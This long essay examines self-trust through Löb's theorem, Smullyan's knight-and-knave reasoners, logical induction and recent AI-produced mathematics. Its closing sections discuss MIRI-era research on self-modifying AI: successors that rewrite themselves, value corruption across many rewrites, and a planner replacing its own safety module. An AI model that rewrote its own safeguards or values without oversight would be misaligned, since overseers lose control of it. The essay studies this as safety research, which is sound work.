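Let Bφ mean that Ruth believes φ now or will believe it later. Smullyan sorts reasoners into types, and each type has all the abilities of the types before it.

| Type | What Ruth can do | Counterpart for a formal system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She believes every truth of elementary logic, and if she believes φ and φ → ψ, she believes ψ | Ordinary logic |
| 2 | She believes (Bφ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → Bψ | P2 |
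| 3 | If she believes φ, she believes Bφ | P1 |
| 4 | She believes Bφ → BBφ | P3 |

A type 4 reasoner's beliefs therefore satisfy the three derivability conditions. She also knows that she is of type 4, so she can prove about herself anything we can prove by elementary logic about all type 4 reasoners.

Löb's theorem also needs a self-referential sentence. Smullyan gets one by sending the reasoner to an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ruth is of type 4, believes these rules, and believes that she will never contradict herself. A native tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." She reasons as follows.

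1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I'll believe what he said, so I'll believe that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. I'll also notice that I do believe it, and I'll have contradicted myself.
3. I never contradict myself, so I'll never believe that he is a knight.
4. That is just what he said. So he is a knight.

Ruth now believes that he is a knight, and she notices that she does. She concludes that what he said was false and that he is a knave, which contradicts her belief that he is a knight. The native is a knight if and only if she never believes that he is, so "he is a knight" works like a Gödel sentence for her beliefs. Smullyan showed that a type 4 reasoner in this position can't believe in her own consistency without becoming inconsistent, which is the second incompleteness theorem applied to a person.

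In the story for Löb's theorem, Ruth has rheumatism, and her doctor says that the island's mineral baths will cure her if she believes they will. She trusts him, but she doesn't know whether she will ever believe that the baths will cure her. Then a native says, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the baths will cure you."

1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. I'll then believe what he said, and I'll notice that I believe he is a knight. From these two beliefs I'll conclude that the baths will cure me.
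2. My doctor says that if I believe this, it will happen. So if I come to believe that he is a knight, the baths will cure me.
3. That is just what he said. So he is a knight.
4. Now I believe that he is a knight, and by step 2 the baths will cure me.

This is Löb's proof in words. The doctor told her only a sentence of the form Bφ → φ, and she came to believe φ. Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if she believes Bφ → φ only when she also believes φ. If, for every statement φ, some native says "if you ever believe that I am a knight, then φ", then every type 4 reasoner who visits and believes the rules is modest.

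### Which conditions people meet

A real patient would probably not be convinced about the baths, so it is worth asking where she differs from Ruth.

One difference is that nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Smullyan admits that a person would have to be something like immortal just to believe every truth of elementary logic. But his two arguments, like the knower paradox, use only a few short inferences, and anyone who has followed the arguments has already made those inferences.

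People also don't have a fixed set of beliefs that a computer could list. Smullyan's arguments don't need such a list, because Ruth can talk about her beliefs in ordinary words without knowing what produces them. It matters more that her beliefs are fixed, since Bφ covers everything she will ever believe, and she never takes anything back. A person who concluded that the native was both a knight and a knave would withdraw something, most likely her belief in the rules of the island. Smullyan recommends that she refuse to believe the rules in the first place. Such a refusal isn't possible for PA, because PA proves the corresponding equivalence for its Gödel sentence.

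People are also not fully aware of their own beliefs. They discover that they have believed something for years without realising it, and hardly anyone has a belief about whether she believes that she believes something. Here too, the argument requires much less than full awareness, since Ruth only has to notice a belief that she has just reached by deliberate reasoning. Smullyan doubts that anyone could believe something while believing that she doesn't.

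People meet the condition about self-reference most easily. Anyone can think about the sentence "I will never believe this sentence." Ahrenbach adds that game theorists rely on self-reference when they define common knowledge, which amounts to "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". Some philosophers say the liar sentence is meaningless. That is harder to say of the sentence about belief, because whether someone ever believes a sentence seems to be an ordinary fact about her.

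So people don't meet the conditions in general, but a careful logician thinking about one such sentence may come close enough for the argument to work. She then has to give something up. Most people probably stop being sure what they think about that sentence and go on trusting themselves about everything else.

### Relaxing the axioms

Ahrenbach, who argued that the standard logics of knowledge can't describe people, proposed two replacements in 2024. Both drop the principle that Ruth always knows what she knows and always believes that she believes what she believes. They keep factivity, and they keep the rules that she never believes a contradiction and that she believes whatever she knows. Each then adds a condition on belief, where Kφ means that Ruth knows φ:

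- Reasonable belief: Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ. She believes φ only if she doesn't believe that she fails to know it.
- Supported belief: Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. She believes φ only if she doesn't know that she fails to know it.

Ahrenbach rejects the stronger condition Bφ → BKφ, under which Ruth would regard each of her beliefs as knowledge. This condition would make her overconfident and restore the awareness of her own beliefs that Löb's theorem requires.

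Löb's theorem is not derivable in either logic. But both logics include factivity and necessitation for knowledge, so by Montague's theorem the knower paradox makes them inconsistent once Ruth can form self-referential sentences about her knowledge, as Ahrenbach insists people can.

The principles that concern only belief imply that Ruth believes she never believes a contradiction, and they remain consistent when she can form self-referential sentences. We know they are consistent because in 1987 Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard found a consistent theory of truth that obeys the same principles, with "true" in place of "believed". So a reasoner who sometimes fails to notice her own beliefs can believe in her own consistency.

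### When the theorem doesn't apply

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, argues that a purely formal system is a poor model of an agent in the world and that a better model removes the difficulty. Even if that is right, a person still needs some other reason to trust herself, because Löb's theorem has no bearing on whether her self-trust is reasonable if she doesn't meet its conditions.

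Someone could write a list with two entries, "2 + 2 = 5" and "everything on this list is true", and draw no conclusions from it. Löb's theorem wouldn't apply, and the second entry would affirm the whole list even though the first is false. A person could likewise escape the theorem by being too careless to follow an argument, but this would make her less trustworthy.

Some forms of self-trust go wrong even when the reasoner doesn't meet most of the conditions. Suppose Ruth is only of type 1, so she may be unaware of her own beliefs, but she believes she is never mistaken. Smullyan calls such a reasoner conceited. The native again says that she will never believe he is a knight.

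1. If he is a knave, what he said is false, so I'll come to believe that he is a knight. I'm never mistaken, so he would be a knight after all. Therefore he is a knight.
2. Then what he said is true, and I'll never believe that he is a knight.

At step 2 she denies believing what she came to believe at step 1, so her conclusion at step 2 is false. Her belief that she is never mistaken led her to this conclusion, though she may never notice the error and so may never contradict herself.

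If a person's trust in herself is justified, the justification has to come from somewhere else, such as how often she has been right. But no person's record supports the claim that she is always right.

### The preface paradox

The philosopher David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) starts from the custom of authors using a preface to thank colleagues and take responsibility for any remaining errors. Some authors go further and say there are errors. One of Makinson's examples is R. L. Wilder, who writes in the preface to *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics* that the book's errors are not the fault of the people who helped.

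Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the statements in such a book. The author believes each of them, since otherwise she would have taken it out. But readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that at least one statement in this one is false:

¬(s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ … ∧ sₙ).

She knows that her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable. An author who claimed that her book had no mistakes would seem rash.

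Makinson tentatively answers that each of her beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admits that this has an unwelcome consequence, because she would then have to change her beliefs to make the set rational, and it is hard to see which one she should change. Almost fifty years later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he blamed the rule that lets someone who accepts two statements also accept their conjunction. He called that rule unreliable for uncertain conclusions.

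Suppose the book has 1,000 statements, the author is 99.9 per cent sure of each, and errors in different statements are independent. The probability that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. She can therefore consistently be almost certain of every statement and think that the book probably contains an error.

Lucas said that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. This author has noticed her contradiction and has no good reason to correct it. If we count her near-certainties as beliefs, her beliefs are inconsistent, but she doesn't go on to believe everything, because she doesn't combine a thousand of them into a single belief.

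I think this is what most people mean when they say they trust their own reasoning. For each conclusion φ, the author is nearly certain that if she has asserted φ, then φ is true. But she denies that all her assertions are true. A mathematician has the same reasons to be cautious about her published theorems. Some trusted systems have turned out to be inconsistent, so she also has reason to be a little cautious about axioms.

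### The same confidence in a machine

A machine can have this attitude. It could prove theorems by fast but fallible methods and check a sample of its results by slower ones. If 997 of 1,000 sampled results were correct, it can assign a probability of 0.997 to the next result being correct. It can also predict that its next 10,000 results will include some errors.

It can even be confident that the axioms it uses are consistent. If PA is sound, both PA with Con(PA) and PA with ¬Con(PA) are consistent. We can extend each to a complete consistent theory, give the first a weight of 0.99 and the second 0.01, and let the probability of a sentence be the total weight of the theories that contain it. Every theorem of PA then has probability 1, and Con(PA) has probability 0.99. We chose the 0.99 ourselves, so the example shows only that such confidence is logically possible.

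It matters how the machine expresses its confidence. A consistent theory S can't prove both that every theorem of S has probability 1 and that 0 = 1 has probability 0, even though, as *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) points out, a sentence with probability 1 need not be true. From those two claims, S could conclude that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of S, which is Con(S), and so S would be inconsistent. The same argument works if we replace "probability 1" with "probability at least 0.01". A machine can be 99 per cent confident that its theorems are true, but if it proves that contradictions have probability 0, it can't consistently *prove* that all its theorems are even slightly probable.

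There is also no program that computes, for every sentence, probabilities that obey the usual laws and give 1 to everything PA proves, because such a program would separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes, which no program can do. Giving probability 1 to every *truth* of arithmetic is harder still. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic even defines the probabilities in Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's framework, where the truth of an arithmetical sentence fixes its probability. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

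### Probabilistic reflection

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied how much a machine can know about its own probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where they had worked on the problem at a workshop, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem (MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013)). Let P(φ) be the probability that the machine gives φ, and let the language contain a symbol for P itself. Their scheme is that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

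if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

In words, if the machine's confidence in φ is strictly between a and b, the machine is certain that its confidence is in that range. They proved that some assignment P satisfies both this scheme and the laws of probability.

The strict inequalities are essential. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

1. Suppose that P(G) < 1. By the scheme, the machine is certain that P(G) < 1.
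2. But this is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. So P(G) is in fact 1.
3. Since the machine is certain of G, it is certain that P(G) < 1, and this is false.
4. By the scheme, it is also certain that P(G) is greater than 0.99, greater than 0.999, and so on.

The machine is therefore certain that its confidence in G is below 1, but by less than any ordinary fraction. It knows its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not always exactly.

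It also can't be certain that its probabilities obey the scheme and the laws of probability. If it were, it could go through steps 1 and 2 itself and become certain that P(G) = 1, while also being certain that P(G) < 1. This is much like the second incompleteness theorem.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky explains that the proof of this result, which uses a fixed-point theorem, shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute it. The scheme also concerns how accurately a machine estimates its own confidence, so a machine could satisfy it and still assign high probability to many false statements.

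### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that deals more directly with trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes it more briefly. On each day n, the algorithm assigns probabilities Pₙ(φ) to sentences φ, such as those of arithmetic, while a separate process keeps proving theorems. The probabilities act as prices at which imaginary traders can buy and sell bets on the sentences. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the algorithm kept making mistakes in a predictable pattern, some trader could make such profits, so a logical inductor has to stop making them.

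One consequence is the self-trust property. Let f(n) be some day later than n, and let p be a probability. Slightly simplified, the property is

Pₙ(φ ∧ P_{f(n)}(φ) > p) ≳ p · Pₙ(P_{f(n)}(φ) > p),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, the program now gives φ a probability of about p or more, *on the assumption* that it will later give φ a probability above p. A person has the same attitude if she thinks, "If I'm still 95 per cent sure after checking this next week, it's about 95 per cent likely to be true." The exact theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at p with a gradual one, so that tiny differences near the cutoff don't matter.

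This differs from □φ → φ, which lets a reasoner conclude that φ is true because it has a proof. The program concludes that φ is probable because it will later assign φ a high probability. Self-referential sentences don't lead to a contradiction either. If a sentence is true exactly when today's probability for it is below one half, the probabilities on successive days approach one half.

A logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems also has a confidence in PA's consistency that resembles a mathematician's. For any computable function f, it becomes nearly certain, as n grows, that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols, even if f grows so fast that nobody could check all those proofs. But its probability for Con(PA) itself converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

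These guarantees hold only in the limit, so we can't use them to work out on which day the program's trust in its later probabilities becomes accurate. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on anything interesting. The property gives the program reason to trust only later stages of itself, not a different program. Finally, the guarantees assume that the theorems it learns from are consistent. If PA were inconsistent, the program would keep growing more confident that PA has no short proof of a contradiction until it was shown one.

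## What computer mathematics shows about the claims of Lucas and Penrose

Logical inductors are too slow to do interesting mathematics, but other programs now do a great deal of it and have solved research problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Whether this counts against Lucas and Penrose depends on which of their claims we consider. Both claim that no program, even in principle, can list exactly what an idealised mathematician could prove. Penrose also believes that mathematical understanding depends on something in the brain that no computer can simulate. If so, real computers should do worse than real mathematicians on any problem that requires understanding.

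### The record at the end of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shared a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture that one of its unreleased models had found. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, contains ten more results on long-standing open problems. In September the company announced a solution to one form of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

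On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from a test with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many manuscripts include proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

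Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after releasing them, and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

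A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in its paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* also reports that in late October OpenAI claimed a result on another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof, so nobody outside the company can yet judge the claim.

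The Riemann hypothesis was still open when Koellner used it as an example. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean code that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the Mathlib Initiative, which formalises mathematics in Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers.

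Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and found a substitute for the step that fails for whole numbers. Claude supplied other crucial steps, and Alpöge says he isn't yet an expert in them (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). The Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

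### What the record refutes

Computers can do original research in mathematics, and anyone who expected otherwise was wrong. The errors in OpenAI's manuscripts don't change this, since mathematicians publish mistakes too, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed a stricter check than almost any human proof.

The number theorist Ana Caraiani calls that proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created (72news.ru's *FT* (2026)). That is a fair way to assign credit, but human mathematicians also rely on structures they inherited, and nobody concludes from this that they lack understanding. A better reason for caution is that the machine didn't work alone, since Alpöge chose the approach.

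A supporter of Penrose could say these programs find proofs without understanding them. 72news.ru also reports that Dongryul Kim, another number theorist, doubts whether anyone understands OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. But his doubt is about human readers, so it isn't evidence about whether the model understood anything.

The reply also shifts the argument from which theorems a machine can produce to whether it has the experience of understanding them. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify objections to machine consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical make-up. They put the objection that consciousness requires a non-computable ability in the first group, and the objection that it requires quantum properties in the last. Penrose's argument from Gödel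 belongs in the first group because it is about which theorems a machine can produce. If a machine could produce every theorem that people can and lacked only the experience of understanding them, Penrose might still be right about consciousness, but Gödel's theorems would not support him.

Computer mathematics doesn't affect Lucas and Penrose's claim about what machines can do in principle. Every theorem that Lean accepts follows from Lean's axioms, and neither Lucas nor Penrose denied that a machine could derive the consequences of a fixed set of axioms. Like a Gödel sentence, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one of Penrose's P-sentences, but it turned out to be provable in a system that people had already written down. A test of Lucas's argument would need a sentence that a person can prove but the machine can't prove by any means it has.

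The machines' failures don't support Lucas's argument either. According to OpenAI, its model left thousands of problems unsolved, but a model that fails to solve a problem in a few hours may still be able to solve it in principle. A failure would also support his argument only if people could do better on the same problem.

### Lucas's challenge to a language model

Suppose a mechanist names one of these models as the machine Lucas has to beat. A language model usually chooses each word at random, with some words much more likely than others. Lucas counts everything a random machine might produce among its theorems. Since a model could write almost any sentence and its negation, the resulting system is inconsistent. Lucas would therefore reject it as a model of a mind.

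A fairer test counts only the statements that the model proves and Lean accepts. If Lean's logic is consistent, the model can't prove that consistency in Lean from the logic's own axioms. A mathematician who trusts Lean will still say that its logic is consistent and conclude that the logic's Gödel sentence is true. But the model can write the same argument in English, without submitting it to Lean. The difference is therefore between what Lean can certify and what someone who trusts Lean will say, and the model can produce both kinds of statement.

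### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a theorem that does seem to give people an advantage. They consider AI systems that either answer a question or abstain, for example by saying "don't know". At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an OpenAI model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and two of its developers discussed in Scientific American why this was progress on the tendency of such models to make things up. The theorem uses three definitions:

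- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. If it answers at random, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof of this, or have tested the system, or be mistaken.
- A system is at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

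Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and at human level all at once. Let A be a system that judges whether programs halt. Suppose for now that A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. Program D submits its own code to A, then loops forever if A answers "halts" and stops if A answers anything else. Ruth trusts A and reasons as follows.

1. Suppose A answers that D halts. Then D loops forever, so the answer is false.
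2. A is accurate, so it doesn't answer that D halts.
3. A always finishes, so D receives some other answer and stops.

Ruth has proved that D halts, and A can't say so. A is therefore not at human level.

In this simple case, Ruth doesn't need to trust A, because she could run D and watch it stop. Another computer could do the same, but A can't, because D can't stop until A answers.

If A sometimes runs forever, D could wait forever for its answer. For this case Panigrahy and Sharan use a different program, which we can call E. E takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed transcript of A's work on P. If the transcript is genuine and ends with A certifying that P halts on every input, E runs P on the same two inputs and returns something other than P's output. Otherwise E returns 0.

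If A is accurate, E always halts, because it runs only programs that A has correctly certified. But A can't certify E. If it did, someone could give E its own code and the transcript of that certification, and E would have to return something different from what it returns. Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step without assuming that A is accurate, but it needs that assumption, because an inaccurate A could certify E, which would then call itself forever. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes accuracy.

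E has infinitely many possible inputs, so Ruth can't check it by running it. Here she really does rely on her trust in A.

The same method also yields problems that A could solve with enough time. For any number T, there is a network of about T points in which Ruth can prove in a few lines that no path leads from one given point to another. An accurate system that she trusts has to run for nearly T steps before it can output that answer, so her trust gives her a shortcut.

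### Where the advantage comes from

Panigrahy and Sharan say they are arguing only that accurate, trusted systems miss some problems that people can solve. They say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they don't claim to have shown what Lucas and Penrose wanted to show.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because without her trust in A, Ruth has proved only that *if* A is accurate, then E always halts. A could contain a proof of that conditional too. This is Putnam's objection to Lucas again, except that Panigrahy and Sharan supply the missing premise by definition. Since Ruth may trust A merely because it has done well in tests, her conclusion is only as secure as those tests. If A is inaccurate and classifies D as halting, D runs forever, and Ruth's conclusion that it halts is false.

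Another program, B, could make the same assumption by taking A's accuracy as an axiom. B can then certify E by Ruth's argument, and it will be right if A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan consider improving A in this way and point out that the improved system has a troublesome program of its own. But Ruth is in the same position as B and PA⁺, and nothing in the proof depends on her being human. A can't adopt the axiom about itself, because if it used Ruth's argument to certify E, E would fail to halt on some input and A would no longer be accurate.

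The construction also applies to people. Suppose a program computes Ruth's answers to questions about whether programs halt. We can then write a program that loops forever if Ruth says it halts, and halts otherwise. If she is accurate, she won't say that it halts, but a colleague who trusts her can prove that it does, so Ruth isn't at human level by the definition above.

Lucas would deny that any program computes his answers, but a simple device can illustrate the same limit without such a program. The device displays a question to Ruth, asking whether it will ever stop, and waits a year for her answer. If she says yes, it runs forever. Otherwise, it stops at the end of the year. A colleague who trusts her to answer correctly can say that the device will stop, but Ruth can't give that answer without being wrong, much as Lucas can't assert Whiteley's sentence.

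"Human level" is therefore a very demanding standard. If Lean's logic is sound and people trust it, the combination of Claude and Lean that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would fail to meet that standard because of a single program built around the combination.

### Systems that give probabilities

The trouble may seem to come from requiring that a system never be wrong, so Panigrahy and Sharan prove a second theorem about a system A that always finishes but answers partly at random. They call A calibrated if, whenever its chance of answering "halts" for a program is p, the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt".

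Their new program runs A on the program's own code many times to estimate whether p, the probability that A answers "halts", is more than one half. The program loops forever if it concludes that p is more than one half, and stops if it concludes that p isn't. A standard statistical procedure makes this judgement correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, unless p is exactly one half.

- If p is above one half, the program halts at most 1 per cent of the time.
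- If p is exactly one half, the procedure rarely reaches a verdict, and the program halts at most 10 per cent of the time.
- If p is below one half but above zero, the program halts at least 99 per cent of the time.

In each case p is off by more than 0.25, so a calibrated system never answers "halts" for this program, even though the program almost always halts. Someone who trusts the system to be calibrated can prove this.

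But calibration is normally judged across many cases. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be nearly right about each program separately. An ordinary program either halts or doesn't, so if A ever outputs "halts" for a program that does halt, it has to do so at least three-quarters of the time. The author in the preface paradox claims much less. One of her errors could be about a program like D without making her any less calibrated in the ordinary sense.

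## Are people evidence that self-trusting machines can be built?

A machine that plans ahead has to rely on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Löb's theorem makes this look difficult for a machine that acts only on proofs, but people do it all the time. Someone who books a flight months in advance assumes that she will still be able to read a departure board when the day comes. One can turn this into an argument about machines:

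1. People plan on the assumption that their later reasoning will be good, and it is usually good enough for their plans to work.
2. A person is a physical system, and a computer could in principle simulate how she reasons.
3. So there could be a machine that relies on its later reasoning as people do, and with about as much success.

Penrose rejects premise 2 because he thinks the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate. Anyone who accepts both premises should accept the conclusion, but may still doubt that matching people's success would be enough for what a machine might have to do.

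### Steinhardt's objection to the Löbian obstacle

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, used an argument like this against MIRI's research. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that follows the same rule. In reply to *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a 2013 post on the online forum LessWrong by MIRI's then director, Luke Muehlhauser, Steinhardt wrote that "humans seem perfectly capable of making predictions about their future behavior despite this issue" and that he had yet to see an argument for why AI systems should be different.

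Paul Christiano, who had worked on probabilistic reflection, answered that people can do something without anyone understanding it. He knew of no formal framework that captures the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Steinhardt said his point was that human reasoning seems so far from running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems that they are a strange place to start, not that a problem is unimportant if people can solve it.

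Steinhardt's argument is some evidence that the obstacle comes from requiring a proof before every action, and not from self-trust in general, though Christiano is right that the argument doesn't tell anyone how to build the machine. Benja Fallenstein, who studied models of human and animal behaviour at Bristol University and had attended MIRI's workshops, agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but she doubted that it is reliable enough for a machine that rewrites itself.

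### A simulated person who rewrites himself

Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer simulation of his brain that tries to become far more intelligent while keeping his values. The simulated Steinhardt makes billions of mostly small changes to his own mind, using careful but ordinary reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected the changes to leave him with very different values or unable to function, unless he worked out how much confidence each change requires, realised that he couldn't reach it, and stopped long before the billionth. She said that a convincing argument that he could safely make many changes would shift her view of how much Löb's theorem matters.

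Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting his values, and these errors are independent. The chance that he makes a million changes without an error is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 per cent. The table gives the chance of no error for other cases.

| Risk per change | 1,000 changes | 1 million changes | 1 billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
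| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | Over 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99% |

The last figure in the table matches one that Fallenstein gave in an interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser 2013). She said that a risk of failure below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of success over billions of rewrites. Nobody has shown that careful human judgement is anywhere near that reliable.

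The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be. If the only possible problem were a single flaw in the method for checking changes, and the chance of that flaw were one in a million, the whole series would fail with probability one in a million, however long it was. Steinhardt suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory that can make use of such dependence between errors. Suppose a number measures how close the machine is to losing its goals. It starts at 1, never falls below 0, and reaches 100 if the machine loses its goals. If no rewrite raises this number on average, whatever has happened before, the chance that it *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent.

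Fallenstein accepted that this permits slightly larger risks in some circumstances. But someone still has to know that the rewrites don't raise the number on average, and she thought knowing that would take extreme confidence about most of the rewrites.

The calculation also treats every error as fatal. People constantly make mistakes and recover, and Steinhardt thought that an agent that could be thrown into disarray by one wrong prediction wouldn't last long anyway. If the simulated Steinhardt noticed and reversed 999 of every 1,000 harmful changes, a risk of one in a million would shrink to one in a billion, and his chance of surviving a million changes would rise to 99.9 per cent. This is a good reply as long as he can still notice errors. An error that damages his judgement, or changes what he counts as an error, could affect every later decision.

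### Checking the successor directly

Steinhardt also pointed to program analysis, the branch of computer science that proves facts about what programs do. No method can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended, but an analyser can return "unsure". A machine that gets this result for a proposed rewrite of its code can look for a different rewrite that is easier to verify. A proof that the new code behaves as intended doesn't assume that whatever the new version proves is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it.

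Another participant imagined a robot that bakes cakes in a box containing a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. If the robot's planner proposes to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, the module could presumably approve the change without any theory of self-trust. Many useful rewrites may be like this. The problem of self-trust returns when the planner proposes to replace the safety module.

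Fallenstein replied to Steinhardt that direct checks can't cover machines built far in the future. The designer of the first machine in a long series can't analyse the millionth, because a much more intelligent machine will have built it on principles she doesn't understand. She has to argue that each machine builds only safe successors, and the first machine has to be able to reason this way too, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

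This is a serious problem for a designer who wants a guarantee covering the whole series from the start. It is less serious if people can stop after each machine and examine the next one, though they would then be trusting their own ability to understand machines smarter than themselves.

### How people differ from such a machine

In the interview, Muehlhauser described an imaginary John Doe who feels that he could change himself many times and keep his goals, given enough time to think about each change. Fallenstein replied that people who think they modify themselves all the time overlook how small the changes are. No change people can now make to themselves is as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and a self-improving machine would probably change itself much more than that. She thought that if John Doe did succeed, he would do it by proving theorems and having a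 computer check the proofs.

Muehlhauser gave himself as an example. Changing from a fundamentalist Christian to a scientific naturalist greatly altered how he weighed evidence, but as far as anyone knows, his brain kept learning from reward by the same basic method. People's values change too, within limits. Fallenstein observed that people may give up environmentalism but don't come to believe that all everyday tools must be triangular.

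So the human record provides evidence about the changes that come with learning, ageing and changing one's mind, but little about replacing the mechanism that does the learning.

People also don't know their own program. Yudkowsky, answering a similar argument in 2013, joked that a person who looked at her own source code would say "What?" rather than "Oh dear, a Lobian obstacle." But a simulated person could study her code. She would then face Reinhardt's trade-off between knowing her program and knowing that everything she knows is true, but she could still think it very likely that her later conclusions will be right, as a logical inductor does. Not requiring certainty therefore protects people from Löb's theorem at least as much as not knowing their program does.

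People get their confidence largely from experience, which works well when they have faced many similar situations and could tolerate being wrong in some of them. Fallenstein pointed out that nobody can run an experiment to see how a rewrite made today will turn out once the machine is vastly more intelligent and has spread through the solar system. She therefore preferred formal proofs, which can cover situations that nobody can test.

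Fallenstein acknowledged that proofs don't remove the need for evidence. A proof shows how a program behaves on an ideal computer, but a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a real one. She proposed handling such faults with error correction and probabilistic reasoning. Someone also has to write down what "safe" means before a computer can check a proof of it, and Muehlhauser noted how much human labour a correct specification takes. If the specification is wrong, every proof based on it has the same flaw, so even a million correct proofs don't make the flaw less likely. Proofs alone therefore can't give a designer the confidence that Fallenstein wanted.

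Finally, people may trust themselves without good reason. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that people often fail to predict how they will act in a different emotional state. If premise 1 were only that people feel confident about their later reasoning, the argument would show only that a machine can be confident too, which is trivial because any program can print "my later reasoning will be good". The argument is interesting because people's plans often succeed, and it applies only to the kinds of situation where they do.

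### The thesis advisor's theorem

Much of a mathematician's confidence comes from other people. She uses theorems whose proofs she has never read, because she trusts whoever checked them. Fallenstein discussed what happens when a machine tries to do this.

Suppose a machine that reasons in PA finds a theorem prover that also uses PA, and the prover's screen displays a useful lemma but not its proof. The machine can prove that the lemma has a proof in PA, but by Löb's theorem it can't in general infer the lemma from that. If the screen displayed the whole proof, the machine could check it and use the lemma, by what Artemov calls explicit reflection.

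The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested relaxing the rule so that the machine may act if it has proved in PA that the action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that this is provable, and so on for any number of steps. The machine can then use the lemma. Since PA is sound, the relaxed rule never permits an action that PA couldn't prove safe directly, but the machine no longer has to find the direct proof.

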